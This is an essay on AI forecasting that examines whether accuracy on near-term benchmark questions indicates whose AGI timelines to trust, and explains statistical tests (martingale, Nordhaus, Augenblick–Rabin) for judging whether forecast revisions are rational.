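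The choice of questions also makes forecasters more likely to underestimate progress. Researchers design benchmarks to be hard for current systems. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, which introduced the MATH benchmark, reported that accuracy was rising very slowly as models grew. Once a benchmark becomes well known, companies work directly on it. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic often leads its announcements with SWE-bench Verified, and that some people's job is to raise the score. So forecasters are mostly asked about abilities that look difficult but are about to get a lot of attention from developers. Tasks that nobody is trying to automate rarely become questions. More questions like the one about *Angry Birds*, which was still unbeaten in 2023, might have improved the sceptics' record.

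Some of the benchmarks have turned out to be faulty. The median forecast for SWE-bench Verified in the AI Digest survey was 88%, and the actual result was 80.9%. Epoch AI doubted that bad problems explained the gap, because earlier analyses had put the error rate at 5% to 10%. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4% of those had tests that reject correct solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, so a model that solved everything correctly might have scored about 84%, below the median forecast. But the audit also found that models had seen some of the problems during training, which would push scores up, and Epoch AI counted 87% of the problems as solved by at least one model.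 Nobody can say with confidence what the score would have been on a sound version of the benchmark, so the seven-point error is almost no evidence of how good the forecasters were.

OSWorld has a different defect in that its maintainers changed most of the tasks in July 2025, in the middle of the forecast period, and about a tenth of the tasks depend on live web pages. Epoch AI first compared the median forecast of 60% with a result of 66.3% and later corrected the result to 72.6%, which doubled the measured error.

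## Does accuracy on near-term AI questions show whose AGI dates to trust?

In the AI Digest survey for 2025, the AI forecasting researcher Ajeya Cotra came 3rd and Daniel Kokotajlo came 41st. They had earlier compared views with Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, on when AI would be able to do 99% of the jobs people did entirely remotely. *AI Timelines* gives their medians as 4 years away for Kokotajlo, 13 for Cotra and 40 for Erdil, although each had spent at least hundreds of hours on the subject. A reader who knows the survey rankings might well lean toward Cotra's date.

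That step assumes that predicting next year's benchmark scores takes the same skill as predicting AGI. It also assumes that those scores have some bearing on when AGI arrives. And it assumes that people with early AGI dates expected different scores from people with late ones, because otherwise no result could favour either camp. (A gap of 38 places in one survey with a handful of questions is also partly luck.)

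### Two direct tests

The Forecasting Research Institute ran its 2022 tournament partly to find out whether short-run accuracy is associated with particular long-run views. It sorted participants into four groups by their accuracy on the 38 settled questions and compared the groups' median estimates of various risks by 2100. It reports that the correlations between accuracy and those estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

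If the calculation included all 169 participants, a correlation of about 0.15 would have been statistically significant. A strong link would probably have shown up, but a weak one might not have, especially since luck on the 38 questions affected how participants ranked. The ranking also depended mostly on questions that weren't about AI.

The tournament also measured beliefs about risk, which are only loosely related to AGI dates. A person's probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 is roughly their probability of AGI by then multiplied by their probability that AGI ends in catastrophe. So someone who expects AGI in 2030 and thinks it will be safe gives the same low probability as someone who expects no AGI this century.

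Epoch AI split respondents to the AI Digest survey into those who expected HLMI by 2030 and those who expected it later, and compared their scores on the five benchmark questions. Individual scores ranged from about −6 to 2, where higher is better. The early group averaged −0.014 and the late group +0.059, with a p-value of 0.39. That p-value implies that the late group's true advantage could plausibly be between −0.09 and +0.24. This range is narrow compared with the differences between individuals, so the null result is fairly good evidence that any difference between the groups is small.

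The groups tied even though their forecasts differed. Epoch AI found that people in the early group tended to forecast higher benchmark scores. That would have helped them on Cybench and OSWorld, where AI did better than the median forecast, and hurt them on SWE-bench Verified, where it did worse.

However, nine in ten respondents expected HLMI by 2040, so the survey compared people who expected it within about five years with a late group who mostly expected it within fifteen. It can't show how someone who expects AGI in the 2060s would have scored.

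### The same benchmark scores, different dates

People can forecast a late AGI date because they expect benchmark scores to rise slowly, or because they expect scores to rise quickly without AI becoming nearly as useful as the scores suggest. Epoch AI sees this as a crucial difference between Eli Lifland and Erdil. Lifland's median for AGI was around 2031 at the time of the exchange Epoch AI describes. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) puts full automation of remote work about 20 years away, with around a 30% chance that it happens within ten.

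In the AXRP interview, Lifland recalls that when the group began writing *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo thought AI systems were already very good at most things except long-horizon agency, the ability to keep making progress on long tasks with many steps. METR's time horizon measures this ability fairly directly, so if it is the main thing missing, a forecaster can extend the trend until the horizon is long enough.

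Erdil objects that no benchmark captures the ability to automate remote work. Real workplaces are messy, and he thinks people who picture research as writing code and reasoning about experiments leave out much of what makes the job hard. METR (2026) accepts part of this about its own tasks, noting that they are all self-contained, whereas most months-long human work requires collaboration. None of the tasks involves going back and forth with a person, so METR can't say whether an AI with a three-year horizon could do a three-year job alone or only with regular feedback from a manager.

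Suppose two forecasters agree that the time horizon is now four hours and doubles every four months. One thinks AI will be able to replace researchers when the horizon reaches a working month (160 hours), which is 5.3 doublings, or 21 months, away. The other thinks it must reach ten working years (20,000 hours), which is 12.3 doublings, or 49 months, away. They will get identical scores on every question about next year's time horizon, but their dates for automated research are more than two years apart. A third forecaster could accept the same trend and put the date decades later because she thinks the tasks used to measure the horizon omit most of what a job involves.

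Forecasters can also change how they convert the same benchmark into a date. After outside critics found errors and weaknesses in the *AI 2027* timelines model, the AI Futures Project addressed them. According to its *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, these changes moved the median date for a superhuman coder by 27 months with Lifland's inputs, from August 2027 to November 2029.

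The group's model assumes that the time horizon should at some point start growing faster than exponentially, because AGI would arguably have an infinite one. METR says the model's date depends heavily on how sharply growth accelerates, and that there is little data on this.

Erdil prefers to extrapolate revenue. He estimates that jobs people can do remotely pay about \$20 trillion a year worldwide, and asks when AI revenue could reach that level. Revenue at the chipmaker Nvidia would reach it in seven or eight years if it kept growing at its past exponential rate. He expects growth to slow, as it did for internet companies, whose revenue doubled about ten times in the 1990s and at most twice since, after inflation. He finds it most plausible that the growth rate will fall by about 30% with each doubling.

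Near-term scores could hardly separate this view from a much faster one. Suppose revenue needs seven more doublings and the first takes a year. At a constant pace, all seven take 7 years. If each doubling happens at 70% of the speed of the one before, they take 26 years. Yet revenue is the same on both paths after one year, and after two years it is 4 times the starting level at the constant pace and about 3.2 times at the slowing pace. Two forecasters who expected these paths would be almost equally accurate for the first two years, even though their final dates are 19 years apart.

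Revenue growth also counts a little against both camps. The AI Digest respondents expected HLMI far sooner than Erdil expected remote work to be automated, yet they guessed only about half the leading AI companies' true revenue. Revenue is the kind of measure Erdil considers most reliable, and it grew faster than even these respondents expected. One fast year can't show whether growth will slow later, but it is evidence against a slowdown having already begun at those companies.

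### How much five good forecasts prove

Suppose one camp gives a benchmark result a 40% chance and a rival camp gives it 20%. If the result occurs, it favours the first camp by a likelihood ratio of 2 to 1 (0.40/0.20).

If the first camp gave each of five independent results twice the probability that the second camp did, and all five occurred, the evidence would favor the first camp by $2^5$, or 32 to 1. A reader who had trusted the camps equally should then give the first 97% of their trust, and the camps would be easy to rank after a year. But AI benchmark results are unlikely to be independent, because a new training method that improves programming often improves mathematics too.

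A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose each year is either good or bad for AI in general. In a good year AI passes any given benchmark with 95% probability, and in a bad year with 5%. The first camp gives a good year a 39% chance and the second camp gives it 17%. These figures reproduce the 40% and 20% for a single benchmark. The probability that AI passes all five is

$$P(\text{all five}) = g \times 0.95^5 + (1-g) \times 0.05^5$$

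where $g$ is a camp's probability of a good year. That comes to about 30% for the first camp and 13% for the second, a ratio of 2.3 to 1. After the first benchmark the ratio was already 2 to 1, and the other four added very little. Once a reader knows that it was a good year, further passes tell them almost nothing about which camp to trust.

Epoch AI reports that scores on FrontierMath and OSWorld are "quite correlated" with scores on the survey's other three benchmarks, perhaps because all five reflect a single underlying capability. The model above probably exaggerates the effect, because the ratio depends on whether forecast errors are correlated, and strong AI systems can do well on every benchmark without that being true. In the survey, the errors on SWE-bench Verified and Cybench went in opposite directions, so the errors were not fully correlated. The ratio for five benchmarks is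 somewhere between 2 and 32, and we can't narrow that range without a longer record.

Even a ratio of 32 to 1 would be evidence only about the two camps' benchmark forecasts. A forecaster who made the same benchmark forecasts as the first camp but shared Erdil's doubts about what they mean would score just as well, and her AGI date might be decades later.

### Forecasts that ran for 25 years

If we had a large collection of old short-range and long-range forecasts, we could check whether the people who were accurate at short range were also accurate at long range. Muehlhauser (2019) looked for records of forecasts made at least ten years ahead and concluded in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* that it is hard to learn much from the ones that exist.

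Many of the forecasts were too vague to judge. One from 1964, for example, was that automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. Muehlhauser asks whether a machine that could only pass IQ tests would count. Others were precise but hard to check. Researchers checking a 1980 forecast that 400 cities would have more than a million people in 2000 could find figures only for other years. Forecasters rarely gave probabilities, and usually nobody had recorded what a simple rule would have predicted. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody connected with even the most prominent long-range studies ever checked them afterward, so the forecasters had little reason to try hard. Most of the forecasts in the tournaments that made superforecasters famous covered only the next one to six months.

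Philip Tetlock had collected some 25-year forecasts, and the last of them came due in 2022. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored them in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (2024). Tetlock had asked 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked about changes to national borders. People counted as experts on a topic if they said they had worked or written on it.

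| Topic | Experts' average Brier score | Others' average Brier score | Added error per year of lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| New nuclear powers | 0.034 | 0.057 | 0.002 |
| Border changes | 0.097 | 0.092 | 0.005 |

The nuclear experts did better than the other participants, mostly because they were better at distinguishing events that would happen from those that wouldn't. At 10 and 25 years they also easily beat both a rule that predicted no change and one that used the true frequency of new nuclear powers, which nobody could have known at the time. On borders, expertise made no detectable difference, and accuracy fell faster as forecasts looked further ahead.

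This is some support for trusting a short-run record, because an advantage that appears at five years can last to 25, at least within one subject. But the experts' advantage at spotting future declared nuclear powers rests on only three countries (India, Pakistan and North Korea). The significance test also treats 126 combinations of country and period as separate observations, which makes the result look firmer than it is. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge other weaknesses. They chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a chance, they describe the period as placid, and participants spent about a minute on each country.

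The study's forecasts of nuclear war are a closer parallel to AGI, because there has been no nuclear war since 1945 that could be used to estimate a frequency. In 1997 the proliferation experts gave a 5% chance of nuclear weapons being used in combat within 10 years and 11% within 25, while the other participants gave 13% and 18%. No nuclear weapons were used, so the experts scored better. But the two groups' longer-term forecasts were almost the same. The experts gave 29% within 50 years and 40% within 100, and the others gave 30% and 42%. Trusting only the more accurate group would therefore barely change a reader's estimate for 2097.

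The experts' lead also depended on the war not happening. Tetlock and colleagues calculate that if it had broken out by 2007, the experts would have had a worse Brier score than the others, 0.85 compared with 0.73. Similarly, the lead of someone who dismisses AGI depends on AGI not arriving.

### Questions that divide the camps

Forecasters can learn more from near-term questions if they choose ones on which the camps strongly disagree. Suppose the first camp's probability $p$ is correct and its rival says $q$. Counting both possible outcomes, each question adds on average

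$$p\ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

to the logarithm of the likelihood ratio in the first camp's favour. The table shows how many independent questions it would typically take to reach 10 to 1.

| First camp says | Rival says | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 50% | About 460 |
| 40% | 20% | 22 |
| 80% | 20% | 3 |

The 22 in the middle row is higher than the five results that were enough for 32 to 1 because, in that earlier example, all five occurred. Usually some won't, and each failure favours the rival by 4 to 3.

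Even if forecasters disagree strongly about a near-term question, its answer might have nothing to do with AGI. Conditional forecasts can show whether the two are related. The organiser asks for the probability of a large event, then asks what that probability would be if a particular smaller event happened first.

METR and the Forecasting Research Institute tried this in a 2025 pilot with eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters. The large event was a threefold acceleration of AI progress, defined as a two-year period before 2029 in which "effective compute" grows as much as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. Effective compute combines the computing power used to build a model with improvements in algorithms, measured by how much more computing power the older methods would have needed to match the newer model.

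The experts' median probability was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. METR then asked them to suppose that AI had done better than human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects. The experts' median rose to 20.5% and the superforecasters' to 18%, which shrank the gap from 12 percentage points to 2.5. Both groups would have learned little from AI beating people on RE-Bench, whose tasks take about a day, since many of them already expected AI to reach the top of that benchmark by 2027.

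Almost all the change came from the superforecasters. If we treat their medians as one person's beliefs, the original 8% is a weighted average of the 18% they would give if AI succeeded at the month-long projects and some lower number they would give otherwise. That lower number can't be below zero, so they must have given AI at most a 44% chance of succeeding. The experts' forecasts barely changed, either because they already expected AI to succeed or because they think success would mean little for the speed of progress. A survey can settle this by also asking everyone how likely AI is to succeed at the projects, which is needed anyway to work out which group the result would favour.

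The experts and superforecasters still disagreed about what AI would do to society when told to assume a tenfold acceleration in progress. METR asked about extreme events such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year. Without assuming any acceleration, the experts' median estimates were above 18% for every such event and the superforecasters' were below 0.5%. Both groups raised their estimates when told to assume faster progress. Most of the experts thought a threefold acceleration would imply AGI, while the superforecasters were divided on that. None of these medians is very stable, because there were 18 participants and some of their estimates differed by several orders of magnitude.

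A good question for comparing Lifland and Erdil would be whether AI research speeds up before AI transforms the rest of the economy. *AI 2027* depends on this happening. Erdil thinks shortages of computing power for experiments and of real-world data would hinder it, and in 2025 he did not expect a substantial acceleration until AI had automated much of the economy. He gave about a 10% chance that, at some point in the next decade, algorithms would improve ten times faster for at least a few months while the stock of computing power no more than doubled.

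In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate. If the estimate is right and extra computing power doesn't explain the speed-up, it counts against what Erdil expected. But the AI Futures Project hadn't expected such a speed-up so soon either, and an outcome that surprised both Lifland and Erdil may not favour either by much. To judge how far it favours Lifland, we would need to know what probability Erdil would have given it.

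Forecasters can find more such questions by working backwards from a distant prediction. When Anthropic predicted powerful AI by early 2027, a writer at Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, put the chance at around 6% and described what progress up to 2027 would have to look like for the prediction to be likely. The writer gave Anthropic some credit for making a prediction, but wished it had also published intermediate ones so that readers could start judging the forecast well before its deadline.

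It would also help if forecasters announced in advance how much a result would change their forecasts. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, the writer reports a change after the fact. Their probability of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 rose from around 15% to just under 30%, or by a factor of about 2.4 in odds, partly because AI had succeeded on very large programming tasks that are easy to check. If the writer had published the factor they expected beforehand, readers could have checked whether the revision matched it, and people with later dates could have published theirs for comparison. Tetlock and colleagues propose something similar for the dispute over long-range forecasting itself, in which rival schools would negotiate bets on questions that divide them and stake their reputations on changing their minds as agreed.

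Another batch of questions from the 2022 tournament will be resolved in 2030. Some are closer to Erdil's concerns than any benchmark is, such as those on labor force participation in rich countries and the share of US output from software and information services. The Forecasting Research Institute plans to use the answers to test whether people who forecast well five to eight years ahead have different long-run views from the other participants.

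## When does a drifting forecast reveal an error?

Forecasters revise their AGI dates far more often than tournament questions resolve, so the revisions offer evidence sooner. The usual complaint is that anyone could have predicted the revisions.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about the dangers of advanced AI for more than two decades, made this complaint about Metaculus in a public Facebook post. He said that a slightly better reasoner spends life watching other people "slowly update in excruciatingly predictable directions" that the reasoner had jumped to six years earlier. He also wondered whether Metaculus would get saner answers if it asked users what its forecast would be in three years. If they already expect a different number, they should presumably adopt it today.

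Gregory Lewis, who writes about forecasting, replied that good forecasts often move in a predictable direction, so a steady drift is poor evidence of bad reasoning. Yudkowsky is right that some predictable changes are mistakes, but many aren't, as Lewis says. Whether a predictable change is a mistake depends on how large the possible changes are, as well as how likely.

### The likely change and the average change

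Suppose a forecaster gives a bill a 90% chance of passing, and a key senator will announce her position next week. If the senator supports the bill, the forecaster will go to 98%. If she opposes it, the forecaster will drop to 10%. For 90% to be the right number today, the chance of support has to be about 91%, because

$$0.91 \times 98\% + 0.09 \times 10\% \approx 90\%$$

So the forecaster can be 91% sure that her forecast will rise next week and still be right not to raise it now. The likely rise is 8 points and the unlikely fall is 80 points, and the two cancel out on average.

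This is the martingale property. If $p_t$ is a rational forecaster's probability for a fixed event today and $p_{t+1}$ is her probability at the next revision, then

$$E[\,p_{t+1} \mid \text{what she knows today}\,] = p_t$$

Under the ordinary rules of probability, the average change a forecaster expects in her own forecast is zero. Her probability today is the average of the probabilities she would hold after each possible piece of news, weighted by how likely that news is. If she expected to hold 93% on average next week, she would already believe 93%. A rise may still be more or less likely than a fall.

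Lewis points out that a forecaster who leans one way should normally expect the next piece of evidence to favour that side. In January 2022, for example, Metaculus gave Emmanuel Macron about a 60% chance of re-election as president of France. If good news for Macron would raise a 60% forecast to 63% and bad news would lower it to 54%, good news has to be twice as likely as bad. A good forecaster's record will therefore often show a string of small rises on questions where the favourite wins.

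Lewis also argues that a crowd moving toward your position is weak evidence that you were right to hold it so firmly. Suppose a well-calibrated crowd gives 90% to each of ten events, an overconfident person gives 99% to each, and nine of the events happen. In those nine cases the crowd drifts up toward her, and she can boast that she got there first. But the crowd forecast better, with an average Brier score of 0.090 to her 0.098.

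Yudkowsky has a different mistake in mind, which is revising too slowly. Suppose the evidence justifies moving from 20% to 60%, but a forecaster dislikes abrupt changes and moves only halfway to the right number each month. She reports 40%, then 50%, then 55%. After the first revision, anyone who knows her habit can expect another rise of 10 points *on average*, which violates the martingale property.

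The sluggish forecaster and the one who followed Macron both produce a rising line on a chart. A rising line is some evidence of sluggishness, because sluggish forecasters produce them more often, but one participant in the dispute put the likelihood ratio at only about 2 to 1 and admitted making up the number. To tell the two forecasters apart, an outsider has to look at many questions and check whether the falls are frequent and large enough to balance the rises.

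### Why median dates slip

Even a perfect forecast can drift steadily when the question has a deadline. Suppose a ten-sided die will be rolled once a day for ten days, and forecasters must estimate the chance that a zero will come up. The chance is about 65% at the start. If no zero appears, it falls to 61% after the first roll, 41% after the fifth and 10% after the ninth. A perfect forecaster produces this smooth decline about 35% of the time. The rest of the time, the forecast jumps to 100% when a zero appears.

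A forecast of AGI can drift just because time passes without AGI. Suppose a forecaster thinks AGI has the same chance of arriving in every year that it hasn't yet arrived, and her median is ten years away. That implies a chance of about 6.7% a year. If five years pass without AGI and she learns nothing else, the chance per year is unchanged. Her median is therefore still ten years away, which makes her median date five years later than before. Her probability of AGI by the original date has fallen from 50% to 29%.

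She has made no mistake. At the start she gave a 29% chance that AGI would arrive within five years, in which case the probability would have gone to 100%. The average over both possibilities is

$$0.29 \times 100\% + 0.71 \times 29\% \approx 50\%$$

The same average for the median date doesn't balance. If AGI arrives within the five years, everybody knows the date, which comes on average about 2.4 years after the start. If it doesn't, the median is 15 years after the start. Weighting these by 29% and 71% gives 11.3 years, although the original median was 10. So the median moves later on average even if we count every possible outcome. The martingale property holds for probabilities of fixed events and for the mean arrival date, but not for medians. (Forecasters can't easily switch to means, because anyone who leaves some chance that AGI never arrives has no finite mean date to report.)

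The shape of the forecast also strongly affects how far the median slips. In each row below, the median starts ten years away, and five years then pass without AGI or any other news.

| How the forecaster spread the probability | New median, in years after the start | Chance of arrival by the original date |
|---|---|---|
| Equally over the next 20 years | 12.5 | 33% |
| Same chance every year until arrival | 15 | 29% |
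| About 9% in the first year, then a lower chance each year that AGI fails to arrive | 20 | 25% |

The forecaster in the last row takes a long wait as evidence that the problem is hard. Her median slips two years for every year that passes, even though she updates correctly. The probabilities in the right-hand column differ much less than the medians do, because they don't depend on how each forecaster distributed probability over the years after the original date.

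In *Threshold Martingales and the Evolution of Forecasts*, Foster and Stine (2021) show that this kind of fixed threshold is a good basis for tests in general. They take a forecast of a future quantity, choose a threshold, and track the probability that the quantity will fall below it. For a rational forecaster, this probability has the martingale property whatever the shape of the forecast. If the quantity is AGI's arrival date and the threshold is the end of 2030, the test tracks the probability that AGI arrives by then.

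Even fixed-date probabilities need a correction while AGI has not arrived, because the 50% average above includes worlds in which it arrived early. In the remaining worlds, including ours, rational probabilities for a fixed date tend to fall and rational medians tend to move later, so a later median is by itself very weak evidence of error.

The correction is to ask what the old forecast already implied about a quiet period. If $F(d)$ was the forecaster's probability of arrival by the deadline and $F(t)$ was her probability of arrival by now, then without any other news her probability for the deadline should have become

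$$\frac{F(d) - F(t)}{1 - F(t)}$$

In the example this is (0.50 − 0.29)/0.71, or 29%. If she now says 40%, she has responded to news by raising her forecast 11 points above that, even though her headline probability has fallen and her median may have moved later. Similarly, after one year without AGI the 50% should have become 46%, so someone who still says 50% has become more optimistic about the speed of progress. The passage of time can't explain a median that moves earlier while AGI is absent.

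Some bias remains after the correction. Forecasters sometimes get news that AGI is close, and such news is more often correct in the worlds where AGI then arrives. The worlds without AGI contain a disproportionate number of false alarms, so even good forecasters there seem, in hindsight, to have overreacted a little.

A forecaster who keeps pushing back her date for AGI may be updating correctly, but every year without AGI still worsens the log score of her original forecast. A test of her revisions doesn't count those years against that forecast.

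### Do revisions predict one another?

In *Forecasting Efficiency* (1987), the economist William Nordhaus turned the martingale property into a test. He considers forecasts of the same event, such as economic growth in a given year, made at successive dates. A forecast is weakly efficient if it uses all the information in the forecaster's earlier forecasts. In that case the revisions should average zero, and past revisions shouldn't help predict the next one.

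An analyst can check both with a regression. Let $r_t$ be the change in the forecast at date $t$, and estimate

$$r_{t+1} = a + b\,r_t + \varepsilon_{t+1}$$

where $\varepsilon_{t+1}$ is the part of the next revision that the last one doesn't predict. For a rational forecaster, $a$ and $b$ are both zero. A positive $b$ means that a rise tends to precede another rise, as with someone who takes in news slowly. A negative $b$ means that forecasts tend to bounce back.

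For the forecaster who always moves halfway to the right number, $b$ is exactly 0.5, however much news arrives between revisions. Readers who know this can correct her forecast by adding her last revision to it again. If she moves from 20% to 40%, the corrected forecast is 60%. Like overconfidence, this regular sluggishness makes a forecast look worse without destroying the information in it.

Another check, possible once the outcomes are known, is whether past revisions predict the forecast errors. A Bank of England paper, *Rational expectations and fixed event forecasts*, applies this test to inflation forecasts. If inflation tends to come in higher than forecasts that were raised the month before, the forecasters are not raising them enough.

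The paper has seven inflation outcomes, typically with 23 monthly forecasts of each. That is far more data than anyone has for AGI, but it is still a small sample. Clements (1997), in *Evaluating the rationality of fixed-event forecasts*, suggests pooling revisions across events when there are only a few for each. An analyst of AI forecasts could pool revisions to questions about benchmarks, revenue and chip sales. But revisions made in the same month often respond to the same announcement, so they aren't independent.

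Without a correction, this regression will give the wrong answer on median AGI dates. Rational forecasters move their medians later in quiet years, so the average revision won't be zero, and a string of these revisions will look like forecasters updating too slowly.

### Is there too much movement, or too little?

Nordhaus's test checks whether successive revisions tend to go in the same direction. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, test whether a person's beliefs move more than the drop in her uncertainty justifies. Someone who swings repeatedly between 30% and 70% without becoming more certain is probably reacting to noise.

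They measure movement by squaring each change in the probability and adding up the squares. They measure uncertainty by $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For a rational forecaster, movement equals the fall in uncertainty on average:

$$E\left[\sum_t (p_{t+1} - p_t)^2\right] = E\left[\,p_{\text{start}}(1-p_{\text{start}}) - p_{\text{end}}(1-p_{\text{end}})\,\right]$$

Consider two forecasters who both start at 50% and end at 80%. Their uncertainty falls from 0.25 to 0.16, a reduction of 0.09.

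| Forecasts | Squared changes | Movement | Reduction in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 70%, 40%, 80% | 0.04, 0.09, 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.09 |
| 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% | 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.09 |

The first forecaster moved about three times as much as her gain in certainty would justify, and the second moved a third as much. Neither result proves anything alone, because the equality holds only on average. Suppose someone watches two tosses of a fair coin and forecasts whether both will be heads. She starts at 25%. If the first toss is tails, she drops to zero, and her movement is 1/16. If it is heads, she goes to 50% and then to either 0% or 100%, and her movement is 5/16. Each case happens half the time, so her average movement is 3/16, which equals her initial uncertainty of 0.25 × 0.75, even though no single pair of tosses produces that number.

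A little algebra shows why the equality holds and what the test is sensitive to. For a single revision from $p$ to $p'$, movement minus the reduction in uncertainty simplifies to

$$(2p - 1)(p - p')$$

Under the martingale property, $p'$ averages $p$, so the expression averages zero. Its average is positive when forecasts above 50% tend to fall and forecasts below 50% tend to rise. The test therefore detects a tendency to drift back to 50%. A forecaster who does this too often has usually given new information too much weight or forgotten what she knew before.

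If $p$ is exactly 50%, the expression is zero whatever happens next. The test would therefore not detect a forecaster who always starts at 50% and then always rises to 75%, even though this pattern clearly violates the martingale property. This is a problem for AGI forecasts because a forecaster's probability of arrival by her own median date is 50% by definition.

The test has another asymmetry, which matters more for Yudkowsky's complaint. On a single question such as AGI by 2040, it could eventually show that a forecaster moves too much, but never that they move too little. Augenblick and Rabin prove that a rational person who starts at 50% has less than a 5% chance of ever accumulating a movement of more than about 2.07. Each swing between 30% and 70% adds 0.16, so about 13 such swings would be enough to reject rationality at the usual 5% standard. There is no comparable lower limit.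 In the die example, the path with no zeros has a movement of 0.05 and a reduction in uncertainty of 0.23, and a perfect forecaster produces it 35% of the time. With more rolls and a smaller chance on each, the movement on that path could be as close to zero as you like.

Across many questions, the test can detect both too much movement and too little. Augenblick and Rabin suggest using the standard statistical version only when total movement is at least 3. For rational forecasters, that takes about 12 settled questions that start at 50%, or about 34 that start at 10%. Sluggishness also tends to change total movement less than overreaction does. In one of their simulations, a person receives 20 pieces of evidence, each of which points the right way 75% of the time, and then learns the answer. If at every step she gives her previous conclusion only 85% of its proper weight, her forecast moves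 66% too much. If she instead gives each new piece of evidence only 85% of its proper weight, it moves 16% too little.

Noise in the reported numbers can make a forecaster look jumpier than she is. If reports scatter around a person's real belief with a variance of $\sigma^2$, each revision adds $2\sigma^2$ of false movement on average. With a standard deviation of three percentage points, that is just 0.0018 per revision, but it adds up to 0.11 over five years of monthly revisions. By comparison, the total movement justified for a question that starts at 50% is only 0.25 from beginning to end. When a panel's membership changes between rounds, the turnover adds the same kind of noise.

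### Testing the whole distribution

The methods described so far test a single number from each forecast, but AI forecasters often publish probabilities for many dates. *Calibrated Probability Forecast Sequences and Measure-Valued Martingales* (Wilkinson and Ferro, 2026) gives a method for testing a sequence of complete distributions.

1. Take two successive forecasts, say from January and June.
2. Draw a random date from the June forecast.
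3. Find that date's percentile in the January forecast. If January gave a 60% chance of AGI by the date drawn, the percentile is 60.
4. Repeat for June and the next forecast, and so on. For the last forecast, use the actual outcome once somebody knows it.

If the forecaster updates coherently, the percentiles are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and independent of one another, which an analyst can check with standard tests. Percentiles that pile up near 100 would show that she keeps moving her forecast later than her earlier ones allowed for.

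Forecasters can pass Nordhaus's test and still fail this one. Wilkinson and Ferro describe someone who uses every piece of news correctly but expects future news to be twice as variable as it is. Her central estimate is always right, so its revisions average zero and don't predict one another. But her distributions are too wide, so the percentiles bunch in the middle. An AGI forecaster could make the same mistake by publishing a sensible median with far too wide a range.

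The method is weakest when the outcome is far away. The spread of the percentiles can be measured on a scale where a coherent forecaster has a variance of 1. With two periods of news left before the outcome, the forecaster in this example has a variance of 0.625, and the difference from 1 is fairly easy to notice. With ten periods left, the variance is 0.925, and a rough calculation suggests that an analyst would need well over a thousand independent revisions to notice the difference. Most of the spread then comes from the random draws, and very little from what the forecaster did.

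Analysts also have to apply the quiet-period correction when they compare AGI forecasts. If a January forecast gave a 3% chance of AGI by June and AGI hasn't arrived, no date drawn from the June forecast can fall in the earliest 3% of the January forecast. Analysts should therefore compare the June forecast with the January forecast conditional on AGI not arriving by June.

### What the tests have found

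Economic forecasters seem to adjust slowly to news. Nordhaus ran 51 tests on forecasts of economic growth and other national statistics, energy use, and oil prices, and in 50 of them a revision tended to be followed by another in the same direction. In *Empirical Tests of the Rationality of Economic Forecasters*, Nordhaus and Durlauf examined about 1,200 forecast changes between 1978 and 1982, from four major forecasters and their consensus. They found that forecasters absorbed news slowly, and they suspect this is because people don't like to look inconsistent.

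That motive seems plausible for AI forecasters as well. A public figure who moves her AGI date by eight years in a week invites questions that she could avoid by moving it two years at a time.

A group's average forecast can also move slowly even when each member revises all at once. Suppose 100 people say 20%, news arrives that justifies 60%, and a different ten of them go straight to 60% each week. The average then rises predictably, by 4 points a week for ten weeks. Real forecasters often revise this way. Professional inflation forecasters, for example, tend to leave a forecast alone for some time and then change it by a lot, which is reasonable if revising takes effort. But averaging doesn't explain all slow revision. In *Intrinsic Expectations Persistence*, Fuhrer looked at individual answers in two surveys of professional forecasters and one of American consumers, and found that individuals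 underreacted to news too.

Forecasters of world politics erred in the opposite direction. Augenblick and Rabin analysed more than 3,000 people from the US intelligence community's tournament, who forecast nearly 300 events between 2011 and 2014. On average, their movement was 20% greater than their reduction in uncertainty. People who moved too much on one question tended to do so on others, so the excess was partly a personal habit. Noisy reporting is unlikely to explain it, because people who really believed 50% would have had to report anything from about 25% to 75% to produce an excess of 20%.

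Augenblick and Rabin found smaller errors elsewhere. An algorithm's estimates of each baseball team's chance of winning, updated after every play, moved slightly too little. After removing rapid fluctuations that probably came from the mechanics of trading, they found that prices on the betting exchange Betfair moved about the right amount overall, but overreacted early in matches and underreacted late in them.

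In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) offer an explanation that could cover all these results. They propose that people can't judge precisely how informative news is, so they treat all of it as moderately informative. As a result, people update too much on weak evidence and too little on strong evidence.

To test this, researchers gave 500 people a simple problem with two equally likely answers and a clue of known reliability. A rational person who sees a clue with 70% reliability should move from 50% to 70%. People overreacted to clues less than about 64% reliable and underreacted to stronger ones. According to the curve fitted to the results, people move to about 53% when a clue should take them to 52%, and to only about 83% when it should take them to 90%. The first error is only about one percentage point, but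 it means reacting to a weak clue as if it were more than one and a half times as strong as it is, and someone who gets a weak clue every day would repeat the error daily.

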